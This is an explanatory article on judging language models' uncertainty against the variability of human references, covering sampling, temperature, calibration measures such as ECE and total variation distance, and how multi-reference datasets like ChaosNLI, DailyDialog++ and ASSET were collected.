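# Judging Language Models' Uncertainty Against the Variability of Human References

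## What would it mean for a model to be as uncertain as people are varied?

A language model assigns probabilities to the text that might follow an input, such as a question or the start of a sentence. Researchers often treat the spread of those probabilities as the model's uncertainty, and one way to check it is to compare it with the variation among people. Several people who translate the same sentence or answer the same message write different things, and some datasets keep all of their answers. The reasoning is that if a model's probabilities represent the task reasonably well, the texts it could produce should differ from one another about as much as the texts people write.

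In one conversation, a speaker asks for help, the other agrees, and the first says, "I want to send this small parcel to Canada." The seminar slides *Large language models & human language processing* (Fernández, 2024) show five replies that people wrote. One asked "To whom?", another asked for the address, and a third asked whether the parcel should go by sea or by air. A fourth gave the delivery time, 10 to 14 working days, and the fifth replied, "So, what do you want me to do?" All five replies are sensible, and each responds differently. The conversation up to that point is the *input*, and each reply is a *reference*, a text that a person produced for an input and that a dataset keeps for comparison. These references come from DailyDialog++, a dataset built by Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), who acknowledge in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset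 and Large Scale Pretraining* that a conversation can have far more than five relevant replies.

A model can also produce a list of different replies to one message. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), the paper that introduced Google's chatbot Meena, prints ten sampled replies to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" One praises the smell and another the fish. One just calls the ocean "pretty and soothing", while another tells a life story that includes snorkelling, a move to Hawaii and a course in marine biology. One begins "I dunno." These ten replies can't be scored against the five about the parcel, because a comparison needs both lists to answer the same message.

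### From next tokens to whole texts

Language models work in tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Each of these next-token probabilities is, as *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) puts it, "one factor" in the probability of a complete response. For an input x and a text y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the whole product is

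p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is given the message about the parcel and assigns "To" a probability of 0.02 as the first token of the reply. After "To" it assigns 0.3 to "whom", then 0.9 to the question mark, then 0.8 to an end-of-reply marker. The probability of the complete reply "To whom?" is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.0043. Each further token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, so a long text usually has a very small probability even when no single token was improbable.

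There are infinitely many possible texts, so researchers can't list the probability of each one and take samples instead. The program picks a first token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the input, computes new probabilities, and repeats until it picks the end marker. Researchers then start over from the same input. If three of ten samples ask for the address, 0.3 is an estimate of the model's probability of asking for it, even if the three use different words. They are counted together because many strings can express one meaning. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives the example of a coin toss, where "heads" and "the coin landed on heads" split the probability of a single outcome between them.

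Sampling also works without access to a model's token probabilities. Companies that sell access to a model often withhold these, and Wagner and Abend note that repeated samples can approximate them. *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software* (2025) describes doing this by running the same input many times, grouping the outputs that mean the same thing, and calculating each group's share of the runs. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) point out that repeated samples let a researcher judge a model "by what it could have generated" as well as by the one text it produced.

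### Decoding and temperature

A decoding method is the rule that turns a model's next-token probabilities into text. Unbiased sampling, also called ancestral sampling, picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes two alternatives that involve no chance. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the highest-scoring results. Other methods still use chance but exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling picks only among the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling picks among the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total.

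This choice can greatly change how varied a model's replies look. The Meena researchers also ran beam search on the question about the ocean and got ten nearly identical replies. The replies either ask why the other speaker doesn't like the ocean or say they don't like it but love it, and some differ only by a comma or an exclamation mark. The model rates these replies as more probable than the sampled ones. On a length-adjusted logarithmic scale, where numbers nearer to zero mean higher probability, the beam-search replies score between −1.70 and −3.31 and the sampled ones between −12.98 and −17.90. Any one reply about snorkelling in Hawaii is very improbable, but there are so many like it that together they can hold most of the probability. A few top-scoring replies are therefore a poor guide to how widely a model's probability spreads.

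Temperature is a setting that widens or narrows the spread directly. The program divides each token's score zᵢ by a positive number T before it applies softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. Suppose a model can continue "She put the parcel on the" with only three words: "table" with probability 0.6, "counter" with 0.3 and "scales" with 0.1. These probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. The ranking of the words stays the same at every temperature, but "scales" goes from about 2% of samples at T = 0.5 to 19% at T = 2.

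For this reason, Giulianelli and colleagues define a text generator as a statistical model combined with a decoding algorithm. Together, these determine which texts come out and how often, so a finding about variability applies to the combination. In its standard configuration, for instance, Meena drew 20 candidate replies at a temperature of 0.88 and output the most probable one. The selected replies therefore have a different distribution from the full set of candidates.

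### What the human answers are a sample of

There is no network to query for human probabilities, so researchers posit a *human distribution*, the unknown probabilities with which a stated population would produce each possible output for an input. Giulianelli and colleagues call it "an implicit or even hypothetical object". The references are a sample from this distribution, much as generated texts are a sample from the generator. *Human variability* is the spread of outputs that people produce for the same input.

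An evaluation has to state which population it means because different groups can have different distributions. Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, use the question "Should we have guns at home?" and expect the answers to depend on where people live and on their social background. A distribution that pools all respondents might not describe any of the groups. Responses can also vary within one person, since a writer who gets the same prompt twice may well write two different stories.

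Human variability has two main sources. People may want to say different things, as the five replies about the parcel show, since asking for an address and quoting a delivery time are different acts. They may also word the same thing differently. Fernández shows five German translations of "Several companies have thus far reacted cautiously when it comes to hiring." For "several" the translators chose *viele*, *einige*, *mehrere* or *diverse*, and one moved the part about hiring to the front. The two sources are not fully separate even here. *Viele* means "many", not "several", and one translator wrote that companies had reacted *mit Vorsichtsmaßnahmen*, "with precautionary measures", which is a slightly different claim from reacting cautiously.

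How much each source contributes depends on the task. The original sentence almost fixes a translator's message, so translations vary mostly in wording, while replies in a conversation can vary in both message and wording. Baan and colleagues add that people can also differ earlier, in how they interpret the input. "I have a date" may refer to an appointment or a fruit. The Greek sentence *Τρώει* can mean that he, she or it eats, so two translators who both try to be faithful may produce different English sentences because they understood it differently.

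### Open questions and missing knowledge

Statisticians commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains because several outputs are possible for the input. For example, however much a model has learned about conversations, the message about the parcel does not by itself determine whether this speaker will ask for the address or mention sea and air. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned but could. A model has this kind if it divides its probability between Ouagadougou and Bobo-Dioulasso when asked for the capital of Burkina Faso, since the question has one answer and better training would supply it.

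Giulianelli and colleagues treat human variability as an expression of aleatoric uncertainty, which is why human references seem suitable for judging a model's uncertainty. But aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can produce the same probabilities. When a model gives every answer the same probability, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) ask in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* whether all the answers are plausible or the prediction shouldn't be trusted.

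In their 2023 paper, Baan and colleagues object that this division conflates where an uncertainty comes from with whether anyone can reduce it. Textbook accounts tie aleatoric uncertainty to the data and call it irreducible. But if people's summaries differ in length because the instructions didn't specify one, the variation is in the data, and a clearer instruction would remove much of it. Extra context, such as telling the model that the second speaker in the parcel conversation is a postal clerk, has a similar effect because it makes some replies likelier than others. So "irreducible" has to mean irreducible for a given input and a given way of collecting answers.

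### Two meanings of "calibrated"

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities can be taken at face value. For language models, "calibrated" has two meanings that require different tests.

*Calibration to correctness* concerns how often the model is right. Among answers given with confidence q, a share q should be correct:

Pr(answer correct | confidence = q) = q.

If a model makes 100 predictions with a probability of 0.9 each, 90 of them should be right. This test pools many inputs and needs only one accepted answer for each. Researchers usually summarise the result as the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

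*Calibration to human uncertainty* concerns each input separately. The model should give every output the probability with which people produce it:

p_model(y | x) = p_human(y | x), for every output y.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, proposed this standard for classification tasks, in which people choose one label from a short list. If 60 per cent of a population would give one answer to a question and 40 per cent another, the model should assign those answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Calibration to correctness applies only across questions, and requires that about 60 per cent of all answers given with a confidence of 0.6 be right. Testing the human standard requires several people's answers to the same input, which most datasets lack.

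Everyday explanations of calibration blur the difference. Baan and colleagues (2024) examine the common wording that an event given a probability of 70 per cent should occur 70 per cent of the time. The "event" may be that the model's answer is right or that a person gives this answer. They link the first reading to epistemic uncertainty and the second to aleatoric uncertainty.

Checking the human standard requires a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A common choice is the *total variation distance* (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences:

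TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|.

If ten people continue the sentence about the parcel and five write "table", three "counter" and two "scales", their shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 estimate the human distribution, assuming that each person answers independently and from the same underlying probabilities. The model gave these words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the TVD is half of 0.2, which is 0.1. Identical distributions have a TVD of 0, and distributions with no output in common have a TVD of 1. The TVD is also the largest disagreement over any event. Here the model gives "table" a probability 0.1 higher than the people do, and no other word or group of words has a bigger gap. Setting the same model's temperature to 0.5 raises the TVD to 0.28, and setting it to 2 lowers the TVD to 0.03.

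Shares of this kind suit single words and labels. The five replies to the message about the parcel are five different strings, so each has a share of one fifth, but a sensible model would give each a probability close to zero. Comparing whole texts therefore also requires a measure of how similar two texts are.

Whichever measure researchers use, they need to know what score people would get. They can find out with a *human control*, which splits the people who answered into two separate groups and compares the groups in the same way. Two groups of people rarely give identical answers, so the distance between the groups shows how small a distance researchers can reasonably expect between a model and people.

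## Why does the usual test of calibration fail when people disagree?

The usual test of calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, so every input needs a correct answer. When people disagree about an input, researchers commonly treat the majority's answer as correct. A model that gave each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it would then fail the test, because its top answer would always count as correct but its confidence would be below 100 per cent wherever people disagreed.

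### How researchers calculate the error

The expected calibration error uses only the model's most probable answer for each input and the probability of that answer, which is the model's confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, divide the range from 0 to 1 into M equal intervals, called bins, and sort the n predictions into them by confidence. The error is

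ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence.

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions of "cat", "dog" or "toad" with five bins, two of which stay empty:

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
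|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.20 |

Each gap is weighted by the number of predictions in its bin, so the ECE is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.20) / 9, or about 0.10. With ten bins, the same nine predictions have an ECE of about 0.18. Two ECEs are therefore comparable only if they are computed with the same bins.

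### An exact forecast that fails

Baan and colleagues based their 2022 argument on an imaginary predictor whose probabilities exactly match the human distribution. Suppose 60 per cent of people label an item A, 30 per cent B and 10 per cent C. The predictor gives these labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its top label, A, is also the majority's, so the prediction counts as correct. The same happens on every item, so the predictor's accuracy is 100 per cent, but its confidence on this item is only 0.6. If every item divides people in the same proportions, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

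On any dataset, this predictor's ECE equals one minus the average share of the majority answer. The choice of bins makes no difference, because accuracy is 1 in every bin and confidence can't exceed 1. To reach an ECE of 0, the predictor would have to give the majority's label a probability of 1, even though 40 per cent of people chose something else. Training or adjusting a model to lower this error can therefore push its probabilities away from the human ones.

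The majority vote removes disagreement by replacing a 60–30–10 split with a single label. Baan and colleagues instead blame the definition of calibration, which they read as assuming that each input has a single right label. That reading seems too harsh, because Guo and colleagues define the label as a random variable with its own distribution for each input, which allows for disagreement.

### Three measures for a single input

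As a replacement, Baan and colleagues proposed three comparisons between the model's probabilities and the shares of people who chose each label.

The *entropy calibration error* is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the human shares. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. A negative error means the model's probabilities are more concentrated than the human shares. The *ranking calibration score* is the fraction of inputs on which the model ranks all the labels in the same order as people do. The *distribution calibration error* is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the human shares. Baan and colleagues consider it the strictest and most informative of the three.

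The table shows how the measures differ on three predictions for the item with human shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The last column gives the ECE against the majority if every item and prediction in a dataset were like those in the row.

| Prediction for A, B, C | Entropy error | Same ranking | TVD | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.9, 0.07, 0.03 | −0.51 | yes | 0.3 | 0.1 |
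| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0 | no | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The overconfident prediction in the second row has a lower ECE than the exact one. The third prediction has no entropy error, even though it gives the highest probability to the label people chose least often. Pavlovic points out this weakness of entropy, and also that a ranking ignores the size of the probabilities.

In practice, a model can be unsure on the same questions as people while favouring different answers, and entropy does not show this difference. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many entropy-based measures of a model's uncertainty align well with human uncertainty on multiple-choice questions, even though the models rarely matched the human groups in their choice of answer or their ranking of the answers.

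### What happened on ChaosNLI

Baan and colleagues tested their argument on natural language inference, a task in which people read a context and judge whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 judgements for each item. In one item, the context is "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and the statement is "The woman is sewing." Of the 100 people, 35 judged the statement correct, 34 incorrect, and 31 chose neither.

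The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa to output probabilities for the three labels and evaluated it on about 1,500 of the items. They then applied temperature scaling, which uses a single temperature for all inputs. They chose 2.0 because it gave the lowest ECE on the test items, a deliberately generous choice that shows the best this method could do. Their exact predictor reports the observed shares of the 100 judgements, so its distance from them is 0.

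| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature 2.0 | Exact predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Mean TVD | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Mean size of entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The exact predictor has the worst ECE of the three, at 0.25, which also means that the majority answer had about 75 per cent of the votes on average. Its ECE is this large partly because ChaosNLI consists of items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. It would be smaller on a dataset with less disagreement.

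Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but little of the distance between its predictions and people's judgements. With an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 0.74, the scaled model's average confidence must have been between 0.71 and 0.77. That is close to the average share of people who chose the majority label, 75 per cent, yet the model was still 0.22 away from people on a typical item. Scaling uses one temperature for all items, so it flattens the predictions on which people agree as well as those on which they don't. Baan and colleagues found fewer very large errors after scaling, but also fewer items with almost no error. The average entropy error went from −0.26 to 0.12, which means the model went from being more certain than people to being less certain.

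To make a human control, the researchers drew 20 of the 100 votes for each item and treated the vote shares as a prediction. They repeated the draw for a second control, then compared the distributions of item-by-item errors. The two controls had almost the same error distribution, with a TVD of 0.022. RoBERTa's distribution was 0.500 away from the first control's, and scaling reduced this only to 0.454. The comparison somewhat favors the controls, because the researchers scored each set of 20 votes against all 100, which include those 20. That overlap is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

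More recent work finds a similar problem with temperature scaling. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) uses 9,553 comments that five annotators each rated for the severity of cyberbullying. It compares models trained on the spread of the ratings with baselines trained without it, with the same calibration applied to both. The models trained on the spread had lower total variation distances and better scores on two other measures. In the paper's examples of split ratings, the temperature-scaled baseline put most of its probability on one level of severity, while the model trained on the spread followed the shape of the human distribution. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) likewise uses Baan and colleagues' argument as a reason to compare whole distributions when people label emotions.

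### Scoring against a randomly chosen person

The exact predictor fails because correctness is scored against the majority vote. It passes if a prediction instead counts as correct when it matches the answer of one person picked at random. When the exact predictor gives A a probability of 0.6, there is a 60 per cent chance that this person chose A. About 60 per cent of its answers with a confidence of 0.6 will therefore be correct, and accuracy matches confidence at every other level too. Its ECE is then 0, apart from chance variation.

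Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) use this version of the test in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They accept the criticism of majority voting but keep the expected calibration error (ECE) because it measures the overconfidence a user would experience when checking a prediction against one person's label. They draw a random human label for every item, compute the ECE, and average the results of 100 such draws.

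In a small artificial example, scoring a model's calibration against the majority vote and scoring it against individual people give opposite results. The data form three clusters. Everyone agrees on the labels in two of them, while in the middle cluster 70 per cent of people choose one label and 30 per cent another. A majority vote gives every item in the middle cluster the same label. Temperature scaling on these votes selects a temperature of 0.62, which makes the model more confident. The expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority falls from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent, but against randomly chosen people it rises from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent.

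On ChaosNLI, scaling to the majority did help, because the original model was badly overconfident. Tao and colleagues used a larger version of RoBERTa and fitted one temperature to the majority labels and another to the human shares:

| | ECE against random people | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 27.8% | 1.384 |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 10.6% | 0.886 |
| Temperature fitted to human shares | 3.2% | 0.862 |

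The log score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to people's labels, so lower is better. It is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting the true probabilities. Fitting the temperature to the majority labels produced most of the improvement in the log score. Fitting it to the human shares instead cut the remaining ECE by more than two thirds but barely changed the log score. A large improvement in calibration can therefore bring the model only slightly closer to people on individual items.

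Scoring against random people also needs much less data. When Tao and colleagues fitted the temperature to one randomly drawn human label per item, the ECE was 2.8 per cent, about as good as with the full shares. A dataset with one label per input can therefore be enough for this kind of calibration if the annotators are representative. But you can't tell from one label whether people would split 60–40 or 90–10 on that input.

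### The constant forecast

Suppose people unanimously answer "yes" to half of a set of yes-or-no questions and "no" to the other half. A model that gives both answers a probability of 0.5 on every question is right half the time, whichever answer it picks to break the tie. Its confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Scoring it against the majority or against a random person gives the same result, because people are unanimous. But the model is 0.5 away from the human distribution on every question, and its probabilities don't show which questions people answer "yes" to.

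*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses a two-input version of this example to show another problem. If the model moves its probabilities slightly towards the right answers, to 0.501 for example, its accuracy rises to 100 per cent but its ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. The total variation distance falls only from 0.5 to 0.499, which reflects how little the model has changed.

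A model that matches people on every input is also calibrated against randomly chosen people, because probabilities that are equal on each input stay equal when averaged over any group of inputs. The reverse is false, since the constant forecast is calibrated in this sense without matching people on each input. Matching is therefore strictly stronger than calibration, but only when the model is scored against random people. When it is scored against the majority, neither property guarantees the other, because the exact predictor is miscalibrated even though it matches people, and the constant forecast is calibrated without matching them.

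Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe the difference with a term, *grouping loss*, and a formula that they credit to Kull and Flach (2015). They imagine a classifier that assigns a 0.6 probability of cancer to a group of patients, 60 per cent of whom have it. The group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another, equally large, in which 20 per cent do. The 0.6 is correct for the group and wrong for every patient's own subgroup. For a proper scoring rule, the average score splits into three parts:

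average score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

Calibration loss is the error that remains after averaging over inputs with the same predicted probabilities. Grouping loss comes from differences among those inputs, and irreducible loss comes from disagreement that no forecast could remove. The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the observed answer, counted as 1 for the answer given and 0 for the others. The constant forecast scores 0.5, all of it grouping loss. On items with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the exact predictor scores 0.54, all of it irreducible loss. The exact predictor scores worse only because people disagree about its items, so raw scores from different datasets can't show which model is closer to the human distribution.

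Measuring the grouping loss directly requires the true probabilities for each input, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues note are hard to estimate except in special settings, such as when each input has several labels. With ordinary data, they divide inputs of similar confidence into regions and compare the average outcomes, which gives a lower bound on the loss. They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language models, especially on data unlike the training data.

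Calibration on average is still useful. Gopalan and Hu describe someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. If the forecasts are calibrated, the best way to use them, on average, is to carry the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 10 per cent. This holds even if each forecast is an average over quite different days. Calibration on average is therefore enough for deciding how far to trust a forecast, but it doesn't identify the inputs people disagree on.

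### When disagreement is error

All of this assumes that the minority's answers are legitimate. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) assumes instead that each input has one true label, which annotators sometimes get wrong. Suppose each annotator mislabels 10 per cent of photos. About 90 per cent of the labels for a photo of an animal will then be "animal". A model that gives "animal" a probability of 0.9 matches the annotators but is underconfident about the photo. If annotators' errors were independent, a majority vote among three of them would be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time, so in this case the majority label is closer to the truth than the proportions of annotators who chose each label.

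Hanada and Futami tested this on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photos that each have an original label and labels from three other people. They reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles. Adjusting a model to match people's average responses cut its ECE against those responses from 2.8 to 0.45 per cent, but raised its ECE against the original labels. Their own method, which estimates the annotators' error rates and corrects for them, lowered ECE against the original labels but raised it against the average responses. The method assumes that annotators err independently and that their error rates depend only on the true label. They could not verify either assumption for these photos.

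Whether a model should match the human shares therefore depends on what people disagree about. Whether a photo shows an animal or a vehicle doesn't depend on what annotators say, but the dispute over whether weaving counts as sewing is partly about what "sewing" means. ChaosNLI used strict quality control to keep out careless answers, but Baan and colleagues acknowledge that separating real disagreement from noise remains a challenge.

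The exact predictor's problem also occurs in tasks without a fixed list of labels. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) considers a question with N equally valid answers. A model that divides its probability evenly among them gives each one 1/N, so with four valid answers its confidence in each is only 0.25. In tests of Gemma 3 12B, correct answers to questions with several valid answers had higher uncertainty scores than correct answers to questions with only one, which made them harder to tell apart from mistakes.

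## Where do multiple human references come from, and what do they sample?

Giulianelli and colleagues compared models with people on four datasets that have at least five references per input. Ilia and Aziz (2024) used a fifth dataset in *Predict the Next Word*, with single words as references. Of the five, only the translation dataset comes from a project that set out to compare a model's distribution with people's. The others were collected for different purposes, such as training story generators or studying eye movements during reading, with methods suited to them.

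### Five datasets

Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, collected German translations from ten translators for each of 500 English sentences chosen at random from the WMT-14 test set. Alva-Manchego, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *ASSET*, paid crowd workers to simplify sentences from English Wikipedia. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) introduced WritingPrompts, three years of posts from a Reddit forum where users post story premises and others reply with stories. DailyDialog++, the source of the replies about the parcel, adds new replies to conversations from an older dataset. Luke and Christianson (2017), in *The Provo Corpus*, had students guess each next word of 55 short passages.

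| Dataset | Inputs | References per input | Writers | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT-14 English–German, extra translations | 500 sentences | 10 | 10 translators per sentence | Translate the sentence |
| ASSET | 2,359 sentences | 10 | 42 crowd workers in all | Simplify by rewording, splitting or deleting, as the worker sees fit |
| WritingPrompts, test prompts with at least 5 stories | 759 prompts | 5 to 92, average 9.6 | Reddit users | Respond freely to the premise |
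| DailyDialog++ | 19,071 conversations | 5 | 2 or 3 in-house annotators per conversation | Write one to three alternative replies, at least 8 to 10 words long |
| Provo Corpus | 2,687 contexts | 19 to 43, average 40 | 470 students in all | Type the word that will come next |

A few people can strongly influence a dataset. ASSET's 42 workers wrote 23,590 simplifications, or about 560 each. In the Provo Corpus, each student worked through five passages and made 227 guesses on average. The same 40 or so students therefore guessed every word of a passage, and one student with unusual habits affects the data for dozens of neighbouring contexts.

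The selected WritingPrompts prompts are also atypical of the forum. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) reports an average of 2.8 stories per prompt, so a prompt with five or more attracted more interest than most. The writers chose which prompts to answer, so the stories come only from people who liked the premise enough to write about it.

### Larger samples, often for fewer inputs

Some datasets have many more answers per input. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) uses 3,085 sentences with the last word missing, each with at least 100 human completions. Psychologists call guessing a missing word like this a cloze task.

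Several recent studies have 100 or more longer answers, but to only a few inputs. *AlienBench* (2026) has 100 descriptions of alien creatures that crowd workers wrote for one prompt. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) uses essays by 240 people on whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) uses 1,018 solutions to a single problem and 481 sets of unusual uses for a brick or a knife. Samples of this size can show rare answers that ten references would miss, but results for one prompt may not hold for another.

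In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) collected 4,479 human-written uses for a rope, of which they analysed 4,000, and a similar number of excerpts from Harry Potter fan fiction. The excerpts are not references in the strict sense, because their writers were not responding to the same prompt. The models were asked for a complete story of 200 to 250 words, while the human texts are excerpts of that length from work written for readers of a fan site. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch could explain some of the differences they found. It probably makes the human texts look more varied, since each writer started from a different idea.

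Language models write some of the references that researchers use. *DRE* (2025) used GPT-4 to write five good replies per conversation for two datasets that lacked them. Such replies may help test a scoring method, but they can't show how much people's replies vary.

### What independence requires

Researchers usually assume that references are drawn independently from the same distribution. Ilia and Aziz make this assumption for the Provo guesses but acknowledge that they can't easily verify it, since they don't know whether the students had similar backgrounds and perspectives. Jacobs and colleagues describe a stricter version, which they call "strong but usually implicit", in which each person picks a word at random with the same probabilities as everyone else.

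The stricter version isn't necessary. Suppose person i gives answer y to input x with probability pᵢ(y | x). The human distribution for a population of N people is the average of their individual distributions:

p_human(y | x) = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(y | x).

If researchers choose people at random from a large population and collect one answer from each, without letting them see each other's answers, they get independent draws from this average, however much the people differ. The sample then partly measures differences in background.

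None of the five datasets is based on a random sample from a broad population. The Provo students attended Brigham Young University, took part for course credit and had an average age of 21. Their guesses are evidence about students like them, who may or may not be the right group to compare a model with. The other conditions fail differently across datasets, and some failures widen the spread of answers while others narrow it.

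### Several replies from one annotator

DailyDialog++ has five replies per conversation but only two or three writers. In between two and four of the ten possible pairs of replies, both replies were written by the same person, depending on how the writers shared the work.

Someone who has just written one reply will avoid writing it again. Suppose half of all people would agree to a request, 30 per cent would ask a question and 20 per cent would refuse. Two people answering separately would give the same kind of reply 38 per cent of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), but one annotator writing two alternatives might never do so. Giulianelli and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why dialogue was the most varied of their four tasks. One person's alternatives also share a vocabulary and a reading of the conversation, which reduces variation, but this effect is weaker.

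Giulianelli and colleagues also warn that separate annotators might all write the first reply that comes to mind, which would reduce diversity. That seems less of a distortion, because if most people would say much the same thing, a faithful sample should contain many similar replies.

### Instructions that rule answers in or out

Sai and colleagues told their annotators to avoid short, generic replies such as "Okay" and "Sure". Two people are most likely to give the same reply when it is short and generic, so the rule should raise the measured variability. Longer replies also leave more room for different words. But the annotators didn't always follow the rule, so its effect is probably smaller than it would otherwise have been. One of the replies about the parcel is just "To whom?", and in another conversation, where one speaker needs to take a business call, the replies include "Sure!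 Go ahead." and "Yes! Sure."

Text simplification offers a more direct look at what instructions do, because three datasets share the same source sentences. For TurkCorpus, workers replaced difficult words but were not to delete content or split sentences. For HSplit, annotators only split sentences, some of them as often as possible and others only where it made the text easier to read. ASSET's workers could do all of these things. Alva-Manchego and colleagues compared the results on 359 sentences:

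| Share of simplifications that | ASSET | TurkCorpus | HSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| split the sentence | 20.2% | 4.6% | 68.2% |
| cut its length by more than a quarter | 31.2% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| leave it unchanged | 0.4% | 16.3% | 26.5% |

The three datasets had different workers as well as different instructions, but differences this large must come mostly from the instructions. The last row matters for variability because any two unchanged copies of a sentence are identical. If annotators work independently, at least 7 per cent of HSplit's pairs should be identical for this reason alone (0.265²), compared with almost none in ASSET. A model that matched the spread of one dataset would therefore not match the spread of another, even on the same sentences.

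The Provo instruction, "Please type the word that you think will come next," narrows the spread in a less obvious way, by asking for a prediction. A student who can imagine several continuations may type only the most likely one. If all students did this and agreed on the most likely word, the sample would contain a single word, even if they would have continued the passage in many different ways.

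### Writers who share a starting point

Translators often begin with a machine's draft and correct it. If several translators correct the same draft, their versions will share much of its wording, which lowers the measured variability. Ott and colleagues do not describe their translators' tools or instructions, so this may have happened in their data. However, Giulianelli and colleagues found that the ten translators rendered "reacted cautiously" in six different ways in one sentence, which suggests that they did not all lightly correct the same draft.

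A clearer case is WMT20, a later test set with three German references for each English sentence. *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (2021) reports that two translators worked independently, while the third reference paraphrases the first as much as possible. The paraphrase can exaggerate how much wording varies, because its writer was trying to be different. It also repeats the first translator's understanding of the English, including any mistakes, so it understates how much interpretations of the sentence can differ.

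Ott and colleagues also found an accidental sample with far more translations. A note in the records of the European Parliament, saying that the President had cut off the speaker, appears 798 times in the English–French training data, with only 36 distinct translations. The counts give a good estimate of how often each translation occurs in these records, but the 798 translations may not be independent, because parliamentary translators can reuse a standard phrase and the same translator may have handled the note many times.

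Reddit writers can read the stories already posted under a prompt. Giulianelli and colleagues think this may help to explain why the stories varied less than the dialogue replies. One prompt required writers to set their contributions to a history book in the same fictional world and make them fit together. The human stories for that prompt resembled one another, while the model, which couldn't see the other stories, produced texts that varied much more. The available evidence suggests that reading other people's work makes stories more similar, although it could also push a writer to avoid an idea that someone has already used.

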